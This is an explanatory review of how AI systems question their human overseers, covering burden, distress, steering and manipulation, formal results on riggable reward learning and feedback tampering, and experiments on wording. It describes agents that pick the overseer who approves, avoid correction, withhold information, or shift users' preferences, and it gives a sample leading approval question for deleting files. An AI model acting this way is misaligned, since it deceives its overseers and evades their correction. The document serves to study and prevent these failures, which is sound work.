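# Which Questions an AI System Should Avoid Asking Its Human Overseers

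## How AI systems question people, and four ways a question can do harm

AI systems learn what people want partly by asking them. During training, paid workers compare a model's answers and grade texts for harmfulness. After release, users pick between two drafts in a chat window, explain which of several designs they had in mind, or approve a step the system is about to take. A *query* is any question, comparison or request for approval put to a person, whether by the AI system itself or by the software that trains it. An *overseer* is a person whose answers train, correct or authorise the system. Overseers include users, testers and *labelers*, whose job is to judge or rank material for training or testing.

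Many questions do no harm, but every question takes time to answer, and some expose the person answering to horrible material. A question's phrasing can also bias the reply, and a system that gains from certain replies may come to ask the questions that produce them.

### Kinds of query

The main type of question used in training is the *preference comparison*, in which a person sees two or more outputs and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person comparing the two answers preferred the longer one.

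Interfaces differ in how much they let the person express. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers who collect these finer grades often train only on which response the person preferred.

People can also be asked to choose the worse option in a comparison. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had workers talk with a model built by the AI company Anthropic and choose between two replies at every turn. Workers with ordinary tasks were asked to pick the more helpful and honest reply. Others were *red-teamers*, who try to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can record and fix the fault. They were asked to pick the more harmful reply.

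A *harm rating* is a question about one text at a time. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked each of 100 people to rate 150 requests that a user might send to an AI system, on a scale from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help trafficking children across borders. The raters had to use their own values to place everything in between.

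Users of a finished product see other kinds of questions. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its model Claude describes a *clarifying question* about which database to use for a new project. Claude writes the question, offers two to four possible answers, and stops work until the user replies. The documentation also describes an *approval request*, which Claude makes before doing something that no rule has approved in advance, such as deleting files. The user can allow the action, refuse it and explain why, or allow it along with all similar actions in future. The answer immediately determines what happens on the user's computer, whether or not a model later learns from it.

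### From an answer to a model's behaviour

Comparisons shape a model through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Engineers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They have it write several answers to the same prompt, and overseers compare them. The engineers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the comparisons. It gives every answer a score r, and the usual formula turns a gap between two scores into a probability:

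P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88. Training adjusts the scores to make the overseers' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The reward model therefore learns which of the available answers people liked better, but not whether any of them was good. Lambert notes that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

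In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting point, since a model that drifts can produce answers that score well but that a person would not like. Nobody needs to read the answers at this stage, because the reward model extends a few people's choices, including their errors, to text that none of them ever saw.

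Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, spell out the procedure's assumptions: that the person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many people's answers recovers the signal. The formula provides no way to check the first two. For example, a click from someone with no opinion is recorded in the same way as a considered judgement.

### Letting the system choose the next question

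Engineers can choose the comparisons at random, but labels are expensive and many give the model no new information. *Active learning* lets the system choose its queries. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and influential RLHF paper, the system trained several reward predictors, used each to predict which of two clips of behaviour a person would prefer, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

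Looking for disagreement has a statistical basis. Suppose overseers would choose A over B with probability p. Under the formula above, the information in their answer is proportional to p(1 − p), and it also grows with the difference between the two options. The value of p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at even odds to about 0.01 at 99 to 1, where the answer is nearly certain in advance. A selection rule based on this principle therefore favors questions on which overseers are closely split.

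Questions can be hard to answer when the options are too similar. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a household robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be right. If the robot chooses questions only to eliminate as many candidate speeds as possible, it asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Either answer would rule out half the possibilities, but no person can see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues prefer to choose questions by information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty, which also accounts for how hard the question is for the person to answer.

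Newer algorithms decide whether to ask at all. In *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), a committee of reward models votes on the best of twenty candidate answers to each prompt. When the votes are spread out, the algorithm sends a pair of answers to an outside judge. When the committee largely agrees, the algorithm labels a pair itself.

### Burden, distress, steering and manipulation

The following invented case involves all four harms, though its central question is the one Bai and colleagues asked their red-teamers. A labeler is comparing two descriptions of a stabbing, the four-hundredth such pair this week. Above them, the model being trained has written, "Reply A dwells on the victim's injuries. Which reply is more harmful?" The model also tends to write replies like B, and its reward will rise if labelers accept such replies as less harmful.

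*Burden* is the time, effort and attention that a query takes from the person. At 45 seconds a pair, 400 pairs take five hours, whatever the texts are about. Bıyık and colleagues show how a designer can include burden in the rule that selects questions, and they let it depend on how many similar questions the person has already seen. Burden may also affect the data. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on the labeler's own preferences as an open question.

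*Distress* is psychological harm caused by the material a query shows or the subject it raises. The labeler might review 399 stabbings without distress and still be troubled by the last one after work. A question can also cause distress without showing anything gory, as when an assistant helping someone write a eulogy for their father politely asks how he died.

*Steering* is a shift in the answer caused by a query's wording, order or options, whether or not anyone intended it. The line about the injuries draws attention to A. B may be worse, because it explains how to avoid arrest, but a tired labeler who is already looking at A may miss that. An engineer could have added the same line just to save people reading time. The form of a question can also steer the answer. A scale without a tie forces someone who sees no difference to choose, and a list of four options makes a fifth harder to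 think of.

*Manipulation* is choosing or wording a query for the answer or attitude it will produce, rather than for what the answer will reveal. In the example, the line is included because it makes "A" more likely, and the system is rewarded for "A". One way to tell manipulation from honest curiosity is to ask whether the system would still put the question this way if both answers earned it the same reward. A rule that seeks information passes this test because it values a question for how well the possible answers distinguish between hypotheses, whereas a manipulative rule values a question more as one particular answer becomes more certain.

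A system can manipulate people through its questions without planning to. If training rewards a model whenever people approve, it may favour questions that bring approval. Even neutrally worded questions can manipulate, for example if the system asks only about pairs in which A is the bloodier text. Mathematicians who study the problem call a learning process *riggable* when the system's own actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up learning.

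Who bears each harm affects which remedies can help. Burden and distress harm the labeler, so shorter shifts or counselling are at least aimed at the right person. Steering and manipulation mostly damage the answers, which harms whoever later relies on the model. Shorter shifts and counselling don't prevent this, because a question can still lead a rested, well-supported labeler to a particular answer.

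### Who decides what to ask

A single query usually results from several decisions made by different people or programs. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a filter for harmful text. Engineers wrote the categories, including violence, self-harm and hateful content, and revised the labeling instructions after regular sessions on borderline cases. An algorithm then chose which texts to label, taking some at random, some that the current filter had scored as likely violations, and some for which the filter's predictions were most uncertain. A labeler could therefore be given a text to read because a program had predicted that it was about self-harm.

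An algorithm's choices often depend on a number that a person set. Li and colleagues picked their 150 requests with a genetic algorithm, which improves a selection by repeatedly varying it and discarding the worse versions. They set it to aim for 64 percent of the requests in the three middle levels of an eleven-step harm scale. The researchers had therefore decided that people should spend most of their time on hard cases, and the software found those cases.

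Claude itself writes clarifying questions and their answer options, in a format that engineers fixed. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that plain-text questions seemed to take users needlessly long to answer, so the company's engineers built a tool that displays them as a menu. For approval requests, Claude proposes the action, and permission rules determine whether a person has to look at it.

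Overseers sometimes have some control over the work too. The red-teamers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) chose topics within their own tolerance for risk. Bai and colleagues warned their workers about upsetting content, often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task, and mostly let them decide what "harmful" meant.

Both the responsibility for a harmful question and the remedy depend on how these decisions were made. If the leading line about the injuries is in a template, an engineer can quickly delete it. If a selection rule keeps sending stabbings to the same labeler, someone has to change the rule or limit how many it sends. If the model wrote the line, it will keep writing others like it, so developers have to change the training that rewarded such lines or check the questions before people see them. Developers are still responsible for choices they leave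 to a model, though the fault is harder to find.

### The cost of not asking

A system that never asked questions would cause none of these harms, but it would have to guess what people want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. One question would have prevented the deletion. OpenAI instructs its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". That wording leaves open the difficult matter of when a question is appropriate.

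Guessing instead of asking causes problems in training as well. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04 percent of a sample of what users typed to OpenAI's models. A labeler reading prompts at random would have to read about 2,500 to find one that could help teach the filter to recognise self-harm. Sparing labelers the disturbing prompts the algorithm selects would therefore either add enormously to their reading or leave a filter that misses what it is meant to catch.

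Developers can sometimes avoid asking a person at all, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Other AI models now do much of the comparing on matters of judgement. But Liu and colleagues warn that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort what the model being trained learns, which is why many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor. Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so people will go on answering questions for some time.

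Several kinds of evidence bear on which questions do harm, and none can replace the others. Formal models can show that an incentive to manipulate exists under stated assumptions, but not how often real systems act on it. Experiments on people measure how much they are steered, and training experiments show what models do when approval is the reward. Clinical studies and surveys count symptoms among people who judge harmful material, many of them *content moderators*, who decide what may stay on a platform. Workers' testimony adds detail that symptom scales leave out, but the workers are usually not a random sample. Usage data record how users respond to real prompts, though seldom why. Tests of query-choosing algorithms and trials of protective measures come closest to showing what would help.

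## Formal models: when choosing the question decides the answer

Suppose a person's answer determines what a system will be rewarded for, and some goals yield more reward than others. The system then gains by getting the answer that leads to more reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when such a gain exists and how an ideal reward-maximiser would respond.

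An *agent* is a program that takes actions, observes what happens and tries to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* is the rule that scores the outcomes. Engineers using RLHF usually fit a reward model first and then optimise against it. Armstrong and colleagues consider agents that learn the reward function while maximising it, which makes human feedback another thing for the agent to optimise. In one example they cite, a program is supposed to ask a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user types it correctly, so its best strategy is to tell the user the password.

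### A child asks one parent

The paper's running example is a child choosing between two careers. The child asks either the mother or the father, always gets a definite answer, and permanently adopts the career that parent names. Banking is the easier life, so a child who ends up with the banker's reward function gets a reward of 10, while a child who ends up with the doctor's gets 1.

There are four possible worlds. Both parents would say "banker", both would say "doctor", or they would disagree in one of two ways. The child has a *prior*, meaning a probability for each world before asking. Armstrong and colleagues change the prior and keep the question, the parents and the rule for obeying them the same.

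Under the first prior, the parents agree, and the child gives even odds to "both banker" and "both doctor". Asking either parent reveals which is true, as people hope a question will.

Under the second prior, all four worlds are equally likely. Neither parent is more likely than the other to answer "banker", so the child can't raise its chance of getting that answer by choosing whom to ask. But in two of the four worlds the parents would disagree, and then the child's career depends on which parent it asks.

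Under the third prior, the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. It learns nothing from the answer, though it can truthfully report that it asked and obeyed.

The same thing could happen in an office. An AI system might need approval to delete some records and be allowed to ask either of two managers, one of whom approves everything. If it asks that manager, it has chosen the answer, even if the request is perfectly worded and the manager is sincere.

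### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. Write μ for a possible world, h for the history of actions and observations so far, and R for a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) assigns goals to worlds such that, for every complete history,

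P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent's confidence in a goal equals its confidence that it is in a world where that goal is correct. Its actions can change what it learns about the correct goal, but not which goal is correct.

The weaker condition, *unriggable*, concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions the agent might hold after history h, weighted by their probabilities. Let π be a policy, the agent's plan for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if

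Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h)

comes out the same for every policy π, from whatever point in the history the agent starts. If it differs between policies, the process is *riggable*.

The second prior passes this test because asking either parent gives the same expected goal, half banker and half doctor. The third fails because the expected goal is entirely banker after asking the mother and entirely doctor after asking the father.

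But the second prior is not uninfluenceable. If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the worlds still possible are "both banker" and "mother banker, father doctor". The child is now certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in both. If the child instead asks the father and he says "doctor", the mixed world is again possible, but the child is certain that medicine is right. No rule can make both careers certain in the same world, so the question does not uncover an existing fact about which career is right.

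Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example in which this gap matters a great deal. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and it normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. "White should win" and "black should win" each keep a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, and an auditor who checked only the average would see nothing wrong. The agent will reverse the rule anyway, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

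Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible worlds, an unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, and so the same best behaviour. The counterpart's goals can differ from the ordinary meaning of the parents' answers. For the second prior, the goal in the world where both parents say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

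### Losing reward for certain

An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss that every one of its possible goals counts as a loss. The reason lies in how it scores a policy. It adds up the reward that each outcome earns under the reward function it will have *by then*:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h).

An easier goal therefore counts as a success in its own right.

If we keep the third prior but the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career follows, then asking her leads to the banker's reward function and a score of 10 − 1 = 9. Asking the father leads to the doctor's reward function and a score of 1, so the child asks the mother. Yet if we hold either reward function fixed, asking the mother instead of the father lowers the score by 1, from 10 to 9 for the banker's and from 1 to 0 for the doctor's.

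Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They proved that an agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never does it. They also proved that a process is riggable if and only if relabelling its reward functions, in some way that preserves weighted averages, would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. So a riggable process need not cause such a loss with its existing labels.

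The theorem means that penalizing a system for asking its human overseers a question may not stop it from asking. A small penalty per query deters questions that bring little information, but a system can gain far more than it loses to the penalty by asking a question that secures an easy goal.

### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone *will write* in an envelope within the hour can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note, because the forgery is no evidence of what would have been written.

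Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and works out, for each world, which reward function that policy would have led to:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h).

If the default is "ask the mother", the right career is the one she would name, whether or not the child asks her. The child may still consult the father, but his answer counts only as evidence of what she would say.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent weighs the two careers equally. They trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one by trial and error, 1,000 times for each set-up, and took the mother's opinion as correct.

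In the first set-up, the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. The standard agent first walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, then walks back and earns 9.5. It has to make the trip because only a spoken answer can change its reward function.

In the second case, both parents are certain to say "doctor". The counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope for a reward of 0.9. The standard agent asks nobody. Because it counts the career as undecided until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, takes it, and credits itself with 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for a step. Asking the father would have earned it at most 0.7. By the correct standard, its reward was −0.1, because it took a step towards the wrong career.

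This second result matters because the agent never asks a question, so an audit of its queries would find no leading wording and no favoured overseer. The parents don't disagree either. The agent can predict that the answer would be unwelcome, and its rules leave it better off not asking. An assistant that expected a user to refuse a plan could be in the same position if its instructions treated silence as partial permission.

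When all four worlds are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects 5.2, the average of 9.7 for a banker and 0.7 for a doctor. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and expects 5.0. But the father contradicts the mother half the time, and the standard agent then earns −0.3, so its true average from asking the nearer parent is only 2.45. When the parents are certain to agree but the agent doesn't know which career they will name, both agents ask the father and earn 5.2 on average.

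The remedy still requires someone to choose the default policy and to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. The experimenters chose the default "the mother is right" themselves rather than having the agent learn it. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers modify theirs constantly, as OpenAI's engineers did with their labeling instructions, and an agent whose conduct can affect such a revision can affect the goal.

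*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical study of badly specified goals, describes a reward function fixed in advance as clearly suboptimal and suggests letting the agent ask its designer about outcomes it is unsure of. The two papers are in tension because questions that help repair a faulty goal also give the agent a way to influence the repair. Armstrong and colleagues leave to later research whether an "almost unriggable" process could remain easy to change.

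### Avoiding the overseer, and interrogating one

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call the same danger *feedback tampering*, in which an agent improperly influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. They also use a small grid, where the agent should push diamonds into a goal area but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Other squares let the agent flip the signs of these rewards itself.

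A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects everything. A second design judges all future events by its *current* reward function and anticipates that a corrected version of itself would act differently. It avoids both the user and the switches, and gathers rocks. This agent is protecting a goal it already has, whereas Armstrong's agent avoided its parents to preserve an uncertainty that brought it more reward. The two would look much the same to the user.

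Everitt and colleagues describe two solutions. An agent can plan as if its reward function will never change, and then it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches. Or it can treat the user's intention as an unknown fact to learn about, and then it visits the user as soon as possible. The second design is uninfluenceable, and under the stated assumptions its only reason to affect the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative.

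An uninfluenceable agent may still burden or distress the user to get information. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might "forcefully interrogate" the user. An agent that values answers and gives no weight to the user's time or peace of mind can ask a thousand sincere questions about the worst day of someone's life. Because uninfluenceability protects only the answer, and not the person giving it, burden and distress need their own limits.

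Everitt and colleagues also suggest combining the two designs in an agent that learns about the user's intention but plans as if nobody will alter its learning process. It would have no reason to resist if people did alter the process. This eases the difficulty over run-time changes, though only by having the agent plan on an assumption that its designers know to be false.

### Asking, or predicting the answer

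The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised similar worries on Arbital, a wiki where he set out problems in controlling very capable systems. In *User manipulation*, he argues that a system that takes instructions will, by default, predict more success if its users give it easier ones. His *User maximization* (2016) traces this to how designers write the objective. If they tell a system to maximise the chance that it carries out the user's instructions, and the instructions are a variable inside that formula, they have told it to influence the user. The counterfactual remedy amounts to moving the instructions outside the formula.

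Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, argued in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* about whether it would be safer for an AI to ask less and predict more. Christiano proposed altering any system that consults people so that it consults them only occasionally, and otherwise predicts their reply and acts on the prediction. He argued that human involvement in every large decision would soon become impractical, because people would need AI advice to answer, and those advisers would have questions too. He thought the altered system could fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original would have failed as well.

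Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could predict people well enough. He thought it would be much easier to build a cautious system that avoids needless side effects and reports the large ones for a person to check. He also feared that a powerful search for plans people would approve would find one they would approve by mistake, with fatal results. In that case, neither a correct prediction that people would say "yes" nor their actual "yes" would protect them.

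The counterfactual agent that earned 9.9 supports Christiano's side of this argument, since it acted on the mother's answer without hearing it. That works because the experimenters let it learn exactly what she would say. For a routine preference comparison, a predictable answer seems a good reason not to ask. Authorisation is different because a user who approves a deletion gives permission as well as information about what they want. An agent doesn't have that permission just because it is confident the user would have agreed.

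### Questions in disguise

An assistant may have a motive to hide things from someone even if it wants exactly what they want. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a person and an assistant who share a reward function that only the person knows. Each sees only part of the situation. *Observation interference* means choosing an action that leaves the person less informed than an otherwise equivalent action would.

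One reason to interfere is to find out what the person likes. Suppose someone is choosing between two cafés, and the assistant knows that one has no free tables. If it tells them, they go to the other café and it learns nothing about their taste. If it keeps quiet, their choice reveals which café they prefer, but they waste a walk if they choose the full one. By withholding the information, the assistant in effect asks the person a question without their knowledge.

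Emmons and colleagues proved that this incentive can arise when people choose whatever brings the best immediate result. It disappears if the person plays the game optimally or has a way to tell the assistant what they prefer. In the café case, the assistant could just ask. So a rule that limits open questions may give a system that still needs the information more reason to get it by arranging situations and watching what people do.

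A second reason is human error. In the *Boltzmann* model, people choose better options more often than worse ones, but make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. The formula that turns reward-model scores into choice probabilities is the two-option version of this model. Emmons and colleagues show that if full information would make such a person err more often, the assistant may withhold some of it to make the decision easier. Designers of approval screens face a similar choice when deciding whether to shorten a warning. The model assumes that the assistant shares the user's goals, which can't be assumed of real assistants.

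### People whose preferences change

So far we have assumed that the parents' opinions don't change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, the person has a changing state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

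Whether a system influenced someone depends on how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues call this change the *natural reward evolution* and define it as what would happen if the system did nothing. A system influences a person if their preferences develop differently under its policy than they would have under this baseline. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

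In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. By this measure, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

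Making the system short-sighted would save Bob, but would not solve the problem in general. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases people at once and disappoints them later. A system looking one step ahead always serves it, while one looking further ahead may stop. But they also proved that looking further ahead can create an incentive to change people. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the second set allows a higher long-run average reward than the system could achieve without changing the person, then maximising moment-by-moment ratings over a long enough period always creates an incentive to change them.

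They then compared eight objectives a designer might choose.

| Objective | How it judges the system | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's view at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| Final reward | By the person's view at the end | Any influence that ends in approval counts as success |
| Initial reward | By the person's view at the start | It can trap people in old preferences, or make them miserable in pursuit of an old ambition |
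| Natural shifts | By the views the person would have had without the system | It rules out helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | By each moment's view, provided preferences develop as they would have anyway | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic | By the next step alone | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
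| ParetoUD | By whether every set of preferences the person could reach rates the result at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last of these names is short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". Among policies that satisfy every possible version of the person, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. It is the most careful of the eight, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

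Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their opinions. Whether models trained on approval learn to exploit this is an empirical question.

In their other example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she asks for fast food. An assistant loyal to her original request would refuse and never raise the subject. Suppose another assistant asked her every evening whether she still wanted to keep to the diet. Each answer would be her own, and the thirtieth might well be "no". Asking once a year would give her a chance to change her mind, but asking every night looks more like an attempt to wear her down. The wording is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the two practices apart by inspecting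 a single question.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) offer a way to limit such campaigns. They hold that "elicitation is itself an intervention" because asking people what they want helps to form what they want. Their model therefore separates what the system does from how it presents options and asks for input. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and limits both the difference at any moment and the total difference over time. They suggest that the baseline for a teaching system could be a human tutor rather than inaction.

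This gives designers more freedom than ParetoUD, which Kanwal and Tran criticise because it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. But they don't specify the size of the limits, the measure of distance or the baseline, which are most of what a designer would need to know. Their comparison also uses *expected* preferences, so a question equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged and pass the test, just as the chess agent's trick passed the test for rigging. They also make designers and institutions responsible for how questions are asked, which fits a fixed rating form better than an assistant that writes its own questions, although they do foresee systems that plan both together.

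*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population whose values drift, rather than one changing user. In that setting, even a system that never influenced anybody would have to ask again from time to time. The AI alignment essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that nobody has found a principled line between good counsel and manipulation, because people's goals are themselves unsettled. If that is right, more mathematics won't supply the missing baseline, and somebody has to decide and state which influences are acceptable.

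### What the models leave out

The parents in Armstrong's example never tire, misunderstand the question or mind being asked. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 but places no burden on the parents. A designer could add a penalty for the overseer's effort, as Bıyık and colleagues did for their robot, but the theorems about rigging don't specify how large it should be.

An uninfluenceable process also requires that the answer exist before anyone asks. If the mother has no opinion on her child's career until the child brings it up, there may be no such answer, and the counterfactual remedy will return whatever she would have said to the default question, including any effects of its wording. Everitt and colleagues raise a related difficulty for agents that learn a user's intention directly. The agent never observes an intention, so it can't learn from data how intentions produce answers,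 and the designer has to specify this. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

The agents are just as idealised. Armstrong and colleagues assume that theirs knows how the world works and which probabilities apply, and their test agent had only 36 possible states. A language model has no written-out prior that an engineer could check for riggability. Watching the model wouldn't be enough either, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, one can't deduce whether a process is riggable from the combined reward function that the agent ends up maximising. Everitt and colleagues say their causal diagrams can rule out an incentive but never prove that one is present. They expect their results to carry over to training on data collected beforehand, but they don't show this.

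Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function a person might come to have and how the person moves between them. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the objectives conflict even with perfect knowledge. That seems right for the claim that no objective is safe in every case, but an example with two states of mind can't show how often real users resemble Bob.

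The definition of rigging suggests a test that needs no access to a model's reasoning. If a process is unriggable, the average goal it arrives at should not depend on whom the system chooses to ask. Developers could send half of a set of queries to overseers the system picks and half to overseers drawn at random, then compare the answers. A consistent difference would show that the system's choice of overseer was affecting the result, though the reason for that choice might be innocent, such as one overseer being easier to reach.

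## Experiments on wording: how a question changes its answer

The formal models mostly assume that people have an answer before anyone asks. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested that assumption since the 1960s, often by giving people the same facts in different words and comparing their replies. AI researchers have recently run similar tests on preference comparisons and harm ratings, and on chatbots that ask the questions.

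### Older findings from psychology and survey research

A *leading question* suggests its own answer. The best-known demonstration is Loftus and Palmer's *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb. According to the review *Visual memory*, viewers' average estimate was 32 miles per hour when the question said the cars "contacted" each other, 34 for "hit", 38 for "bumped", 39 for "collided" and 41 for "smashed".

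A stronger verb might lead a viewer hesitating between 30 and 40 to pick the higher number without changing their memory of the crash. A second experiment suggests that the verb can affect memory too. As Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* describes it, 50 people answered a speed question that used "hit", 50 answered one that used "smashed", and 50 got no question about speed. A week later, all of them answered a question about broken glass. The film showed none, but people who had answered the "smashed" question were more likely to report some. *Prototype Effect and the Persuasiveness of Generalizations* notes that later research replicated the speed effect. It suggests that the verb puts the crash in a category, and that people then picture a typical smash instead of the one they saw. A form that asks how "toxic" a joke is likewise gives labelers a category before they have judged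 the joke.

Accurate wording can still steer people, so a reviewer who checks questions only for false statements would miss the problem. In the design that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981, different people face the same choice with the same facts, described differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which lead people to different choices.

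A hypothetical question can change what people do afterwards, even though it asserts nothing. During the 2000 Republican primaries, a poll asked South Carolina voters whether they would vote for John McCain if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child. Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* describes an experiment, published in 2001, in which the marketing researchers Gavan Fitzsimons and Baba Shiv found that questions like this changed how people voted. The effect was stronger when people thought harder about the question, mainly if the hypothetical information was relevant to the choice, and interviews afterwards suggested that they hadn't noticed any influence. Later experiments found that the influence was weaker when people were aware of it, and also when there was a delay before they chose. An assistant that wanted permission to delete a folder could exploit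 this by first asking, "If these files were slowing your computer down, would you want them gone?"

Some people answer questions on which they have no view, and such answers are called *non-attitudes*. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise later research as showing that people without a view answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that many stop doing so when a survey offers "I don't know". Well-informed people also give non-attitudes on questions they have never considered. In a labeling task, the closest option to "I don't know" is a tie, and some scales don't offer one.

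Some people form an opinion while they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. One sign of this is that someone can choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score when rating each on a numerical scale. AI developers use both formats, so the format they choose may determine which reply is preferred.

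People also often can't tell what influenced them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment with four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. To find out whether a layout steers labelers, a developer therefore has to vary it and compare the answers rather than ask the labelers.

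### Three wordings for one comparison

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) steered people on purpose, because an algorithm that learns from comparisons has to assume what people are comparing. If it assumes wrongly, it will learn the wrong reward function.

Their experiments used a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. It loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules, then watched pairs of short drives that began at the same place and said which they preferred. One assumption is that people add up the points scored during each drive, which researchers call the *partial return*. Another is that they judge the driver's decisions by *regret*, the amount by which each move fell short of the best one available:

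regret = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

Here V* is the highest total the driver could still expect from position s_t, and Q* is the highest total still available after making move a_t there. Either quantity can go into the usual formula for comparisons, where less regret is better.

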